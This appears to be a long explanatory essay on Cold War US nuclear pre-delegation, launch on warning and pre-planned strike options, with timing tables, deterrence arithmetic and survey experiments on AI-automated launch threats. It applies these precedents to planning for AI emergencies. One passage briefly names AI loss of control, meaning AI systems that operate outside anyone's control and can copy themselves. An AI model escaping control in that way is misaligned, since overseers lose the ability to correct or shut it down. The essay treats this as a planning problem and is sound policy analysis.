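# Nuclear pre-delegation and launch on warning as precedents for deciding AI emergencies in advance

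## Why nuclear warning leaves minutes to decide

Nuclear pre-delegation and launch on warning are ways to make part of the decision to fight a nuclear war before it starts. The United States adopted both during the Cold War because its planners expected a Soviet nuclear attack to leave only minutes to respond. A president who waited until missiles were in the air to settle who could give orders, what to strike and how to reach the launch crews would probably run out of time, so the planners settled as much of this as they could in peacetime.

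People who plan for emergencies involving artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar question about how much to decide in advance, since events may move faster than the people who have to respond. Deciding early makes the response faster but gives up the chance to look first at what is happening. How worthwhile that is depends on the length of the decision window, the time between learning of a threat and the moment when acting on it becomes useless or impossible. For a nuclear attack, the window can be worked out roughly, minute by minute.

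### From hours to minutes

At first nuclear weapons travelled by aeroplane, which is slow. Even today a US bomber takes about eight hours to fly from its home base to the edge of a target country, according to Bruce Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018). Blair was a missile launch officer in the early 1970s and later became a leading critic of the launch system.

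The United States built the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radar stations across the northern edge of North America, to spot Soviet bombers. In 1960 planners on the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and defence committee, were confident that the line would leave enough time to reach a decision and get American bombers off the ground. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental research group, has published their declassified study. The planners also liked bombers because sending them up is a recallable action, one that a government can undo if the warning proves wrong, whereas a ballistic missile cannot be recalled.

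The intercontinental ballistic missile appeared in 1957. It could fly from the Soviet Union to the United States in about 30 minutes, and the expensive new radar line was useless against it. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a secret history written for the Pentagon, called the missile the dominant strategic fact of the period. They also reported that Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that would carry out nuclear strikes, planned on needing 45 days to go to war in the late 1940s and 15 minutes by the start of the 1960s. Those figures measure how long the bombers and missiles needed to get ready, not how much warning they would get, but as the warning shrank the preparation had to shrink too.

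Better sensors restored some of the lost warning time. The first missile-warning radars, in the early 1960s, gave about 15 minutes' notice. Satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine came into service in the early 1970s and raised the figure to nearly 30. Sensors can add little more, because they cannot detect a launch before it happens.

Submarines cut the time further because they can fire from much closer. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, puts the flight time of their missiles at about half that of missiles launched from Russian territory. A low, flat path could shorten the flight even more. In *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a study for the US government's arms control agency, McDonnell Douglas calculated that a submarine missile on such a path could reach the American missile fields in 10 to 12 minutes.

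Submarine missiles of that era were not accurate enough to destroy missiles in hardened underground silos. Washington was a much easier target, and so were the command posts and radio links through which a president would order retaliation. American officials worried a great deal about decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the people entitled to order retaliation. *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (Burr, 2012) quotes a 1978 finding by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, that a president caught in Washington could command the forces until the attack arrived, or could try to escape and survive, "but not both". According to other studies in the same history, high-altitude nuclear explosions might cut the warning to as little as seven minutes.

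### Three ways of deciding in advance

Pre-delegation gives someone other than the head of government advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. It is a response to the risk of decapitation, in which nobody can reach the president. From the 1960s until 1992, the commander of North American air defence could use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend US or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and only after trying repeatedly to reach the civilian leadership. This was apparently the last formal grant of its kind in the United States, according to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists.

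Launch on warning means launching missiles after sensors report an attack and before the first warhead lands. It addresses a different weakness, the fixed silo, whose position the enemy knows. If the missile has already launched, the enemy hits an empty silo. The alternative is to ride out the attack and decide on retaliation afterwards. The National Security Archive notes that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, defined "launch under attack" identically to launch on warning. Strategic Air Command, however, used the term for launches that waited for firmer confirmation of an attack.

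A pre-planned option is a complete strike plan, prepared in peacetime, that a leader can order by choosing it from a list. The main American collection of such plans was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, whose first version President Eisenhower approved in 1960. Blair estimates that crews could execute a pre-planned option in minutes, while a new one could take hours or days.

Preparing the list is slow, continuous work. The president issues general guidance, the Pentagon turns it into more detailed instructions, and military planners then match weapons to targets while lawyers check the result against the law of war. If Russia dismantles a silo, the planners remove it from the list. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which now runs the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle, "That machine is turning all the time." Staff can improvise a small strike during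 a crisis, but not one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives.

The three arrangements depend on each other. Launch on warning would hardly be possible without a ready-made plan, because there is no time to write one while the missiles are in flight. A commander acting on pre-delegated authority also needs a plan to carry out.

### The American sequence, step by step

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons today, and can do so without anyone's agreement. If another country launched missiles at the United States, satellites would detect the heat of their engines almost at once. Ground stations would pass the data to Strategic Command in Nebraska, to the Pentagon's war room, and to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado that watches for air and missile attack. Warning crews would then have to judge whether North America was under attack, and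 Blair says their first assessment is due within three minutes of the first sensor report.

If the crews thought the threat was real, officers would open an emergency conference by secure telephone. More senior people usually join as the evidence gets stronger, but in a massive surprise attack, Kehler told Knight-Boyle, the officer running the conference would probably bring the president in immediately. Aides might be rushing the president to a bunker or an aircraft at the same time. Blair reports that during exercises and real missile alerts, the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes the president and the head of Strategic Command were the only people on the call.

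Around ten minutes after launch, ground radars could detect the missiles in mid-flight. The United States has five of these radar sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. Radar works on a different physical principle from the satellites' heat sensors, so an error in one is unlikely to occur in the other at the same time. But a president does not have to wait for the radar data and might order a launch on satellite data alone.

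The president would choose from the "Black Book", the list of strike options that a military aide carries in a briefcase. President Carter complained that an earlier version was too dense to use quickly, and planners shortened it. A former aide to President Clinton compared the result to a breakfast menu from the diner chain Denny's. The head of Strategic Command would probably explain the options, and would have as little as 30 seconds to do so in some high-threat situations, according to Blair.

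To prove the order is genuine, the president reads out a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The war room then converts the choice into a coded message of about 150 characters containing the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that these steps could take one minute. The crews check the message against sealed codes in their safes. Land-based missiles could fire about two minutes after the order reached them, and submarine missiles after about 15. Five two-person crews control each group of 50 land-based missiles, and any two crews can launch them by turning their keys, so the missiles would launch even if the other three crews refused.

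### Counting the minutes

The table below uses those figures in a simple subtraction for a land-based missile launched from Russia, and assumes that the president waits for the radar before choosing. It allows the warning crews Blair's three minutes to assess the radar data, which is a generous reading of that deadline. The last line covers the American missile's flight after it leaves the silo. McDonnell Douglas' analysts calculated that a Minuteman, the type of missile still in American silos, remains exposed to nuclear explosions near the launch area for about the first 150 seconds.

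| Step | Minutes used | Minutes left | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking missile leaves its silo | 0 | 30 | Congressional Research Service |
| Radar picks up the missile | 10 | 20 | Knight-Boyle |
| Warning crews assess the data | 3 | 17 | Blair |
| Shortest briefing on the options | 0.5 | 16.5 | Blair |
| War room checks and sends the order | 1 | 15.5 | Knight-Boyle |
| Crews launch | 2 | 13.5 | Knight-Boyle |
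| Missiles climb out of danger | 2.5 | 11 | McDonnell Douglas |

Eleven minutes is close to a best case. The table allows no time for trouble finding the president or for questions, and only half a minute for the briefing. A 1975 study by RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, allowed seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles reached high altitude, compared with five and a half in the last three lines of the table. RAND's figure would leave the president nine and a half minutes, minus any delay in setting up the call. This roughly accounts for the estimate of under ten minutes that Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service both give.

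Other specialists give different estimates. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, cite a figure of at most 12 minutes. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president "at best 2-3 minutes" after the system has confirmed that the attack is real. The estimates probably differ because they assume different amounts of checking before the president decides. In the table, finding out whether the attack is real takes 13 of the 30 minutes. A president willing to act on satellite data alone could gain ten of those minutes, but would be less sure that the attack was real.

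Missiles launched from submarines leave much less time to decide. If the calculation starts from 15 minutes, omits the wait for radar and keeps everything else the same, six minutes remain. Blair also gives "six minutes or less" as the time a president might have to deliberate in some high-threat situations.

### How long it takes to carry out an order

The argument so far assumes that launch crews act quickly, but the evidence for that is less settled than it may appear. In 1971 McDonnell Douglas' analysts allowed 15 minutes between a president's decision and the launch, with four for preparing and sending the order and 11 for the crews to decode it, verify it and fire. Replacing the table's three minutes with 15 leaves the president minus one minute to decide. On those figures, a president who waited for the radar could not have saved the missiles, however quickly they decided.

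Blair disputed the 11-minute figure for the crews' step. In a comment recorded by the National Security Archive, he said the step took three minutes at most, and that 11 minutes may have been the standard in the late 1960s but not afterwards. His correction doesn't change the four minutes for sending the order, so the whole process would take seven minutes and leave the president seven to decide. In 2018 Blair wrote that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the president's order, which would leave the president a little over nine.

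He had done the job himself and recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, so his account of the crew's work deserves more weight than an outside contractor's. Still, the 11 minutes are useful because part of that delay was a rule chosen for safety and coordination. The original standard was six minutes, and the Air Force lengthened it so that no crew would try to launch before all the crews had finished their preparations. That interval can be shortened to leave more time for the decision.

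The contractor's analysts also assumed that the president and advisers would take no time to decide, though they knew this was unrealistic. They wrote that in a surprise attack, just assembling the decision-makers and working out who was in charge "could consume hours".

The bleakest official estimate comes from a 1981 Pentagon study of whether it could carry out a launch under attack. In one scenario, American forces were already on high alert and Soviet submarines fired first at the command system. The study found 3.5 minutes between the first missile breaking the surface of the water and the attacks on the command posts and communications. Warning, assessment, decision and sending the order all had to fit within that time. According to the National Security Archive, the study concluded that no combination of systems and procedures was fast enough. Even with the present-day figures in the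 table, the assessment, the briefing and the order take four and a half minutes, not counting the president's time to decide.

That scenario may have been too pessimistic. Burr points out that little is known about actual Soviet targeting plans, and that Soviet submarines in the Atlantic were vulnerable to American anti-submarine forces. But military planners prepare for worst cases, and this one explains why faster crews could not solve the problem alone. An attack can destroy the people and radio links that carry the launch order well before any warhead hits a silo.

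These deadlines apply to a president who wants to launch the land-based missiles before they are destroyed, or to give an order while the command system still works. A president can instead hold fire, since submarines at sea would probably survive an attack and bombers can take off early and wait. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* (Council on Foreign Relations) that current policy allows a president to ride out an attack, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack.

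This history is relevant to people planning for fast-moving AI emergencies because they could have as little time to decide. They worry most about AI loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Software can copy itself and act in seconds, while the people entitled to shut down a data centre or cut off a network may be asleep or disagree about whose decision it is. Each nuclear arrangement has a rough counterpart for AI. A company could authorise its engineers in advance to shut a system down, a government could act on the first alarm without waiting for proof, and either could keep a list of prepared responses. Planners also have to settle the default action, meaning what happens if nobody decides in time. They can calculate much less than nuclear planners can, because a missile's flight time follows from physics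 and there is no equivalent number for an AI system that has slipped out of control.

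## The case for giving commanders authority in advance

In the worst case that Pentagon planners studied, a president could be dead or out of reach within minutes of the first launch. The generals and admirals in charge of the bombers, fleets and armies might survive longer, but they would be under attack too. Supporters of pre-delegation did not want these commanders to have to choose between waiting for an order that might never come and firing nuclear weapons without permission. They thought it better for the president to decide in peacetime who could order a nuclear reply, to which attacks and against which targets.

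In a late 1959 memo to the head of Strategic Air Command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff described advance authority as an emergency measure, necessary because "communications may be disrupted by an attack" (*Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*). The president was still supposed to decide whenever there was time and a way to reach him.

Even someone who distrusts generals might accept the case for giving them written rules in advance, because a commander without rules would improvise, and might do something worse than the rules would have allowed. William Burr, who edited the declassified papers on pre-delegation for the National Security Archive, thinks presidents approved the instructions partly to make an all-out nuclear exchange less likely.

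### Air defence came first

In the mid-1950s, American planners worried most about a mass raid by Soviet bombers. The bombers would take hours to arrive, but a fighter pilot or a missile battery might have only moments to shoot one down. Aircraft flying high and fast were hard to hit with conventional weapons, but a small nuclear warhead could destroy a plane even with a near miss.

In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended that nuclear warheads become the main armament of American air defence. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) quotes the panel's request for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". The panel wanted to engage attacking bombers as soon as warning systems found them, while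 they were still far from their targets, and doubted that anyone could get the president's permission in that short, hectic period. It expected little harm on the ground because it estimated that all the air defence warheads together would have about the explosive power of one strategic weapon.

A practice alert that June gave some support to the worry about delay. In a letter to Eisenhower, the Department of Defense (1956) reported that the exercise had shown there could be serious delays in authorising the transfer of nuclear weapons to the armed forces, even though no attack had disturbed the officials involved. The letter was about moving weapons out of the custody of a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, not about using them.

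Eisenhower accepted the principle of advance authority in March 1956. After considering a memorandum the Joint Chiefs had written on the subject the month before, he approved an extra sentence in the government's basic security policy. According to *NSC 5602/1 Basic National Security Policy*, an entry in The President and the Bomb, an online collection on presidential control of nuclear weapons, the sentence left it to the president to determine any authorisation "given in advance". It implied that commanders might receive such authority, but only from the president.

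Five weeks later, on 18 April 1956, he granted it for air defence. (The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) puts the approval in late 1956, which is probably when the detailed procedures for carrying it out were ready.) James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, explained in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that the authorisation covered attacks from the air on the United States, its territories and the air defence zones along its coasts. This was a large exception, since air defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal by 1961.

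### From shooting down bombers to striking back

Officials were soon drafting a much wider authority. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarises a draft of February 1957 that would have let a commander use nuclear weapons after failing to get a decision from the president, or after judging that "time and circumstances" did not permit one. Lack of time is harder to verify than a dead telephone line, so a commander with a working line might decide that there was no time to call. But the draft excluded minor attacks, allowed only as many weapons as necessary, restricted them to military targets and required an immediate report to the president.

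In *Use of Nuclear Weapons* (15 May 1957), Smith and Bowie advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept giving the head of Strategic Air Command advance authority to use nuclear weapons if a nuclear attack cut off the president. The State Department had reasons to object, since allied governments would care a good deal about who could start a nuclear war from their soil.

Eisenhower approved the general authorisation a week later, on 22 May. It extended commanders' authority to cover attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad and in international waters, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. The new provisions would not take effect until the Pentagon had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them. This took about two and a half years.

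Concern about allies caused part of the delay. At a meeting in June 1958, Dulles predicted that the instructions would leak, and that allied governments would then restrict American nuclear weapons or even try to expel American forces. Eisenhower agreed that commanders must not violate agreements with host countries. Lay noticed, however, that the earlier draft had required the consent of the country concerned, while the new one required only that commanders respect any existing agreements. Eisenhower did not object to the change.

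### How the instructions worked

The master text carries dates from January 1959 to May 1960, because Eisenhower kept revising it. In late 1959 he approved separate instructions for the heads of Strategic Air Command, the Atlantic Command and the European Command. He called such commanders "Authorizing Commanders" and insisted on approving them personally. The 1957 authorisation had allowed the authority to pass no lower than the commanders of individual armies, fleets and air forces. Eisenhower added a condition that he must specifically approve each delegation to that level.

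A commander could act only on certain attacks. Lay quotes a definition from the 1958 draft that required a major assault posing "an immediate and vital military threat" to the country or its major forces. The final instructions gave examples of such attacks, which Burr (2001) lists in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. They included a submarine launching missiles at the United States, an air attack on a major American force, a major assault on an area abroad that such a force occupied, and a nuclear attack on the United States.

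How hard a commander had to try to reach the president depended on the emergency. The clearest explanation is in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), the source of the table below. President Johnson had just approved an updated version that was "basically the same" as Eisenhower's, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, described it to him in the summary.

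| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against a nuclear attack through air or space | None if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Defence against an imminent missile attack from the sea | None if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
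| Reply to a major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had the most freedom where a mistake would probably kill the fewest people. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that the decision was "a very much less serious matter" when nuclear weapons would hit only military forces. The principle would apply easily to an AI emergency. A company could let an engineer pause one AI system without approval, but require senior approval to cut off a network that hospitals use.

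The Joint Chiefs assumed that the president would have about the same information as the Pentagon, and so would normally give the order to retaliate. The instructions to Strategic Air Command made an exception if the president and the responsible Pentagon officials could not communicate at all, and dealt separately with the case in which the command could not reach the Joint Chiefs either. Censors have removed the passage on what the commander could then do, but according to Burr's commentary on the papers, the commander had instructions to order an attack on Soviet territory if the president was unreachable after a Soviet strategic attack on the United States.

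The authority ended as soon as a commander could communicate with the president or a successor. The Atlantic commander also had to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets, so at least that part of a retaliatory strike could be called back.

Very few people knew about the instructions. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. In 1958 he had allowed only three copies of a revised draft and one sealed copy of the final instructions for each commander.

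### Eisenhower's edits

*Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray* best shows how Eisenhower worked on the wording. Gordon Gray, who wrote it, was then his national security adviser, and the two spent about an hour and a half on a draft on 10 September 1958.

The draft gave examples of attacks that could justify a nuclear reply, including a submarine trying to enter a major American harbour underwater. Eisenhower emphatically rejected this example. He said the navy had other ways of dealing with a submarine and compared the intrusion to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea. He presumably meant that the United States did similar things to the Soviet Union and would not expect a nuclear reply.

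He was also reluctant to accept a paragraph on American forces abroad because he found it too broad, and he asked for tighter wording. In particular, he did not want it to authorise a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union after an attack that neither involved nor threatened the continental United States. The limit in the last line of Bundy's table matches this objection.

Eisenhower also worried about false alarms. He refused to accept the paragraph on retaliation until it gave the commander a means of authentication, and brought up Orson Welles, whose 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion had convinced some listeners that it was real. He wanted it to be very clear that a commander actually knew a nuclear attack on the continental United States had occurred. He then had the word "clearly" added to the general rule, so that commanders could act when time and circumstances "clearly do not permit"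 a presidential decision.

The edits survived in the 1959 instructions to commanders, which included the word "clearly" and an order to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". Before a retaliatory strike, commanders needed proof of the attack under procedures the president had approved. In November 1959, shortly before the instructions went out, Eisenhower told Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defence, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the text.

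A single word is a modest safeguard, since a frightened commander might think the situation was clear. The authentication rule was better because it required a specific check, though that check could be weaker than it sounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to identify every possible means of communication ahead of time and be ready to use them all. Only after establishing that communications were impossible could the commander "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". Much of the surrounding text is still secret and may contain other tests. In the public part, silence from Washington is both the reason the commander needs the authority and evidence of the attack. A technical failure could cause the same silence, though every link is unlikely to fail at once.

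### Nuclear replies to attacks without nuclear weapons

The biggest gap was in what counted as an attack. Burr points out that the instructions did not specifically distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet troops and their allies had suddenly overrun American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe would have had authority to use nuclear weapons first. He would have had to try to reach the president, but only as far as the survival of his command allowed, and a commander losing a battle might not try for long.

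Eisenhower had reservations about giving commanders this authority, according to Burr, but it fitted his approach to war in Europe. American and NATO plans of the 1950s called for using nuclear weapons early in any major fighting there. In December 1954 he insisted that the United States must remain free to use them first if its forces in Europe were under threat (White House, 1954). He meant a decision by the US government, but five years later a general could make that decision if the government was out of reach.

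Lay had found other loose wording in the 1958 draft. It let a commander assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft in an attack belonged to the Soviet Union, China or their allies. Lay wondered whether a crisis in the Middle East might lead a country there to attack American forces. Another paragraph allowed nuclear weapons against all parts of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet or Chinese territory. Lay observed that, with long-range weapons, such a defence might amount to retaliation.

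In January 1961, Bundy warned President Kennedy that a commander who faced "a substantial Russian military action" and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war. Kennedy left the instructions in force. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, concluded by early 1963 that pre-delegation was not in the American interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He nevertheless recommended in March 1964 that President Johnson approve the updated instructions. Neither Bundy nor McNamara had a good substitute for them if Washington was destroyed, which may be why they stayed in force despite both men's doubts.

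### Why killing the president would not pay

Advance authority might also deter an attack. If Soviet leaders believed a few missiles on Washington would leave nobody to order American retaliation, they might be tempted to fire them in a bad enough crisis. If the head of Strategic Air Command could retaliate without Washington, the same attack would gain them nothing, and it might leave them worse off by killing the person most able to limit or stop the war. The National Security Archive's 1998 account explains the 1959 instructions as a means of replying rapidly if an attack killed the president and the other national leaders.

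Advance authority can deter an adversary only if it knows, or at least suspects, that the authority exists. But Dulles's worries about the allies were a reason to keep the authority secret. According to Burr, the existence of the instructions became known only in the early 1980s. For two decades, then, any deterrent effect depended on what Soviet planners guessed.

In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who commanded the continental air defences, told *U.S. News and World Report* that his forces could fire nuclear rockets at a hostile aircraft without asking the president. The *New York Times* reported the story a year later, and the Pentagon then tightened its rules against discussing the matter in public. In Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Eisenhower suggests a vague statement that he had taken the measures necessary "to enable our major forces to defend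 themselves" in extremely critical situations.

Hints like these may have been enough to deter an attack. A Soviet planner considering a decapitation strike would have to be very confident that no surviving general could retaliate, and nothing in the public record justified that. But for the American instructions, the deterrent argument is still weaker than the argument that somebody would need to act, which holds whether or not the enemy knows about the arrangement.

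### British letters and a Soviet bunker

Britain has a smaller arsenal and a simpler arrangement. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, with orders to follow if a nuclear attack has destroyed the British government. The letters stay locked in safes on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The procedure is public, but the contents of the letters are secret. Commentators usually list four possible orders: retaliate, do not retaliate, join an ally's command, or use the commander's own judgement.

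Only the last of these clearly gives the commander discretion. If the letter orders the commander to retaliate or hold fire, the prime minister has already made the decision, and the commander's job is to confirm that the order applies. But American commanders had to judge whether an attack was serious enough to justify a nuclear response and what that response should be. The British letters also apply only once the government is gone, so they don't raise the question of a general using nuclear weapons to save a losing army. They can deter an enemy even if the prime minister has ordered no retaliation, because the enemy can't read them.

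The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the Soviet leadership was still active. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

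There is much less evidence for Perimeter than for the American instructions. Schwartz and Horowitz cite one source for this account, published in 2009, and no Soviet order like Eisenhower's has been published. They also describe Perimeter inconsistently. They define automating nuclear use as building a computer system that could launch by itself once it was turned on, and they treat Perimeter as an example, but they also say that a person in the bunker still had to decide whether to launch. By that description, Perimeter was a form of pre-delegation in which machines determined when authority passed to the person in the bunker.

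The Soviet system also dealt with Eisenhower's Orson Welles problem, but in a different way. It could be triggered only if the communications link was broken and sensors also detected a nuclear explosion. If the description is accurate, the system required physical evidence, whereas the public part of the American instructions lets the Atlantic commander infer an attack from silence. The drawback was that everything depended on the sensors and on whoever was in the bunker.

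### Does a machine make the threat more believable?

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went further, arguing that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI because new weapons are shortening the time to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz cite this argument but do not recommend building such a system, and call such systems incredibly dangerous. They wanted to know whether a threat becomes more convincing when a machine will carry it out.

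The reasoning comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power is close to suicidal, so the other side may not believe the threat. A leader can make it more believable by giving up some control, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. One way to do this is to let lower-ranking officers launch, but an officer can still refuse, while a computer will not take the consequences into account unless someone has programmed it to.

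Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea, using a scenario set in 2030 during an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia. Participants first read an ambiguous warning from Vladimir Putin against the use of NATO missiles or strike aircraft, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. In one version Putin kept the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

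In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, an explicit threat of either kind worked better than an ambiguous one. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% to 56%, and support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. People who read about the AI system put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20%, compared with 10.9%).

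The researchers suspected that they had exaggerated the contrast by telling participants that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. They removed that wording and repeated the experiment in February 2024 with about 1,060 people. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

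The third experiment, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 members of Parliament, each of whom read both variants. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 38.5% if Putin made the decision and 39.1% if the machine did, and they saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident. Yet they were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated.

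That result fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, and so more cautious. Or the MPs may have thought an AI launch system would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

It also has little bearing on Eisenhower's problem. Putin's threat in the scenario protects a conquest, while the 1959 instructions were meant to ensure that someone could answer an attack. Participants knew for certain that the system existed, whereas the American instructions were secret. The experiments compare a leader with a machine, and no participant read a version in which a general held the authority, as in the arrangement the United States used. The surveys do give some evidence that automation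 can make people back down in a hypothetical crisis. But the effect on credibility was strongest among the public and nearly absent among the politicians, who are closer to the people an attacker or a blackmailer would have to convince.

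## The case for launching before the missiles land

Pre-delegation ensured that someone would be left to order a reply, but it did not protect the missiles. By 1975 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, and American officials expected the Soviet Union to build warheads accurate enough to destroy most of them. A surviving general with authority to retaliate might then have had few land-based missiles left to fire.

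Under launch on warning, the silos might be empty when the Soviet warheads arrived, so a first strike would gain much less. Most of the officials and analysts who made this argument hoped that the ability to launch in time would deter Soviet leaders from attacking without anyone having to use it.

### Why an empty silo deters

Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised Eisenhower on science, gave the president an early version of the argument in June 1959. He said that once sensors could detect Soviet missiles taking off, there would be time to fire American missiles "before they are destroyed".

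Harold Brown took up launch on warning in 1970, according to the National Security Archive. Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, was then president of the California Institute of Technology and a member of the American delegation to the arms talks with the Soviet Union. He worried that the SS-9, a heavy Soviet missile, might soon carry several independently aimed warheads. He told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that if the United States could launch on "unambiguous" warning, a Soviet attack on the Minuteman silos would be "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. He thought the country could have this ability by the mid-1970s without much difficulty, but conceded that it was not a "sure tactic".

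Frank Perez, who worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. He reasoned that Soviet planners would see that the Minutemen could launch in time, and that this might be enough to deter a first strike. Perez expected the president to have good information. Over-the-horizon radar and new satellites would detect a mass launch, and another type of radar would then show how big the attack was and where it was heading. He overestimated how quickly that second type of radar could provide anything useful.

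Perez also thought launch on warning would give the president more choice. A president who rode out an attack could use only what was left, whereas one who launched early could fire 200 to 300 Minutemen at military targets far from Soviet cities and perhaps keep the war limited. This is the weaker half of the argument, because Soviet leaders watching that many nuclear missiles approach would have had little reason to see the reply as restrained.

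The physicist Richard Garwin, another government science adviser, defended launch under attack in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1979-80. He argued that it could strengthen deterrence and make up for the vulnerability of the Minutemen.

The fullest analysis is RAND's *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), which allowed seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles reached a safe height. It compared ways of protecting the missiles and found problems with most of them. Stronger silos seemed unlikely to keep working as Soviet accuracy improved, the 1972 treaty on missile defence ruled out interceptors around the silos, and hidden or mobile bases would be very expensive. The study concluded that launching the missiles before the warheads arrived was probably the simplest and most cost-effective way to defeat the attack.

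Paul Nitze, a veteran official on the same arms talks delegation as Brown, thought launch on warning would be dangerous in a crisis. But in 1970 he accepted that the United States might "be forced" into it if its Minuteman missiles became vulnerable. The alternatives he saw were an American first-strike capability or moving all the missiles to sea.

### The attacker's arithmetic

A simple formula shows what the argument claims. Suppose the defender has N missiles in silos. The attacker thinks there is a chance q that they will launch in time, and expects a fraction s of them to survive if the defender rides out the attack. The attacker should then expect this many missiles in reply:

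N[q + (1 − q)s]

Suppose a country has N missiles and a probability q of launching them all before the attack lands. If it doesn't launch in time, only a fraction s survive, so the attacker should expect N × (q + (1 − q) × s) missiles in reply. As an illustration, take N = 1,000, about the size of the Minuteman force, with invented values of s = 0.1 and q = 0.3. With no chance of launch on warning, the attacker expects 100 missiles in reply. With a 30% chance, it expects 1,000 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 370.

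The possibility of launching in time therefore adds Nq(1 − s) missiles to the expected reply, or 270 in this example. The addition is larger the more silos the attack would destroy, so the strength of the argument depends heavily on s. The RAND study suggests that s was far above 0.1 in 1975. In one of its examples, an attack by 1,000 reliable 1.2-megaton warheads, half of which would land within 3,500 feet of their targets, left about 840 silos intact.

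The table below uses the same formula with 1,000 missiles. Apart from RAND's 840 survivors, the inputs are illustrative.

| Chance of launch in time (q) | Expected reply if 10% of silos would survive | If 50% would survive | If 84% would survive (RAND's example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 840 |
| 0.1 | 190 | 550 | 856 |
| 0.3 | 370 | 650 | 888 |
| 0.6 | 640 | 800 | 936 |

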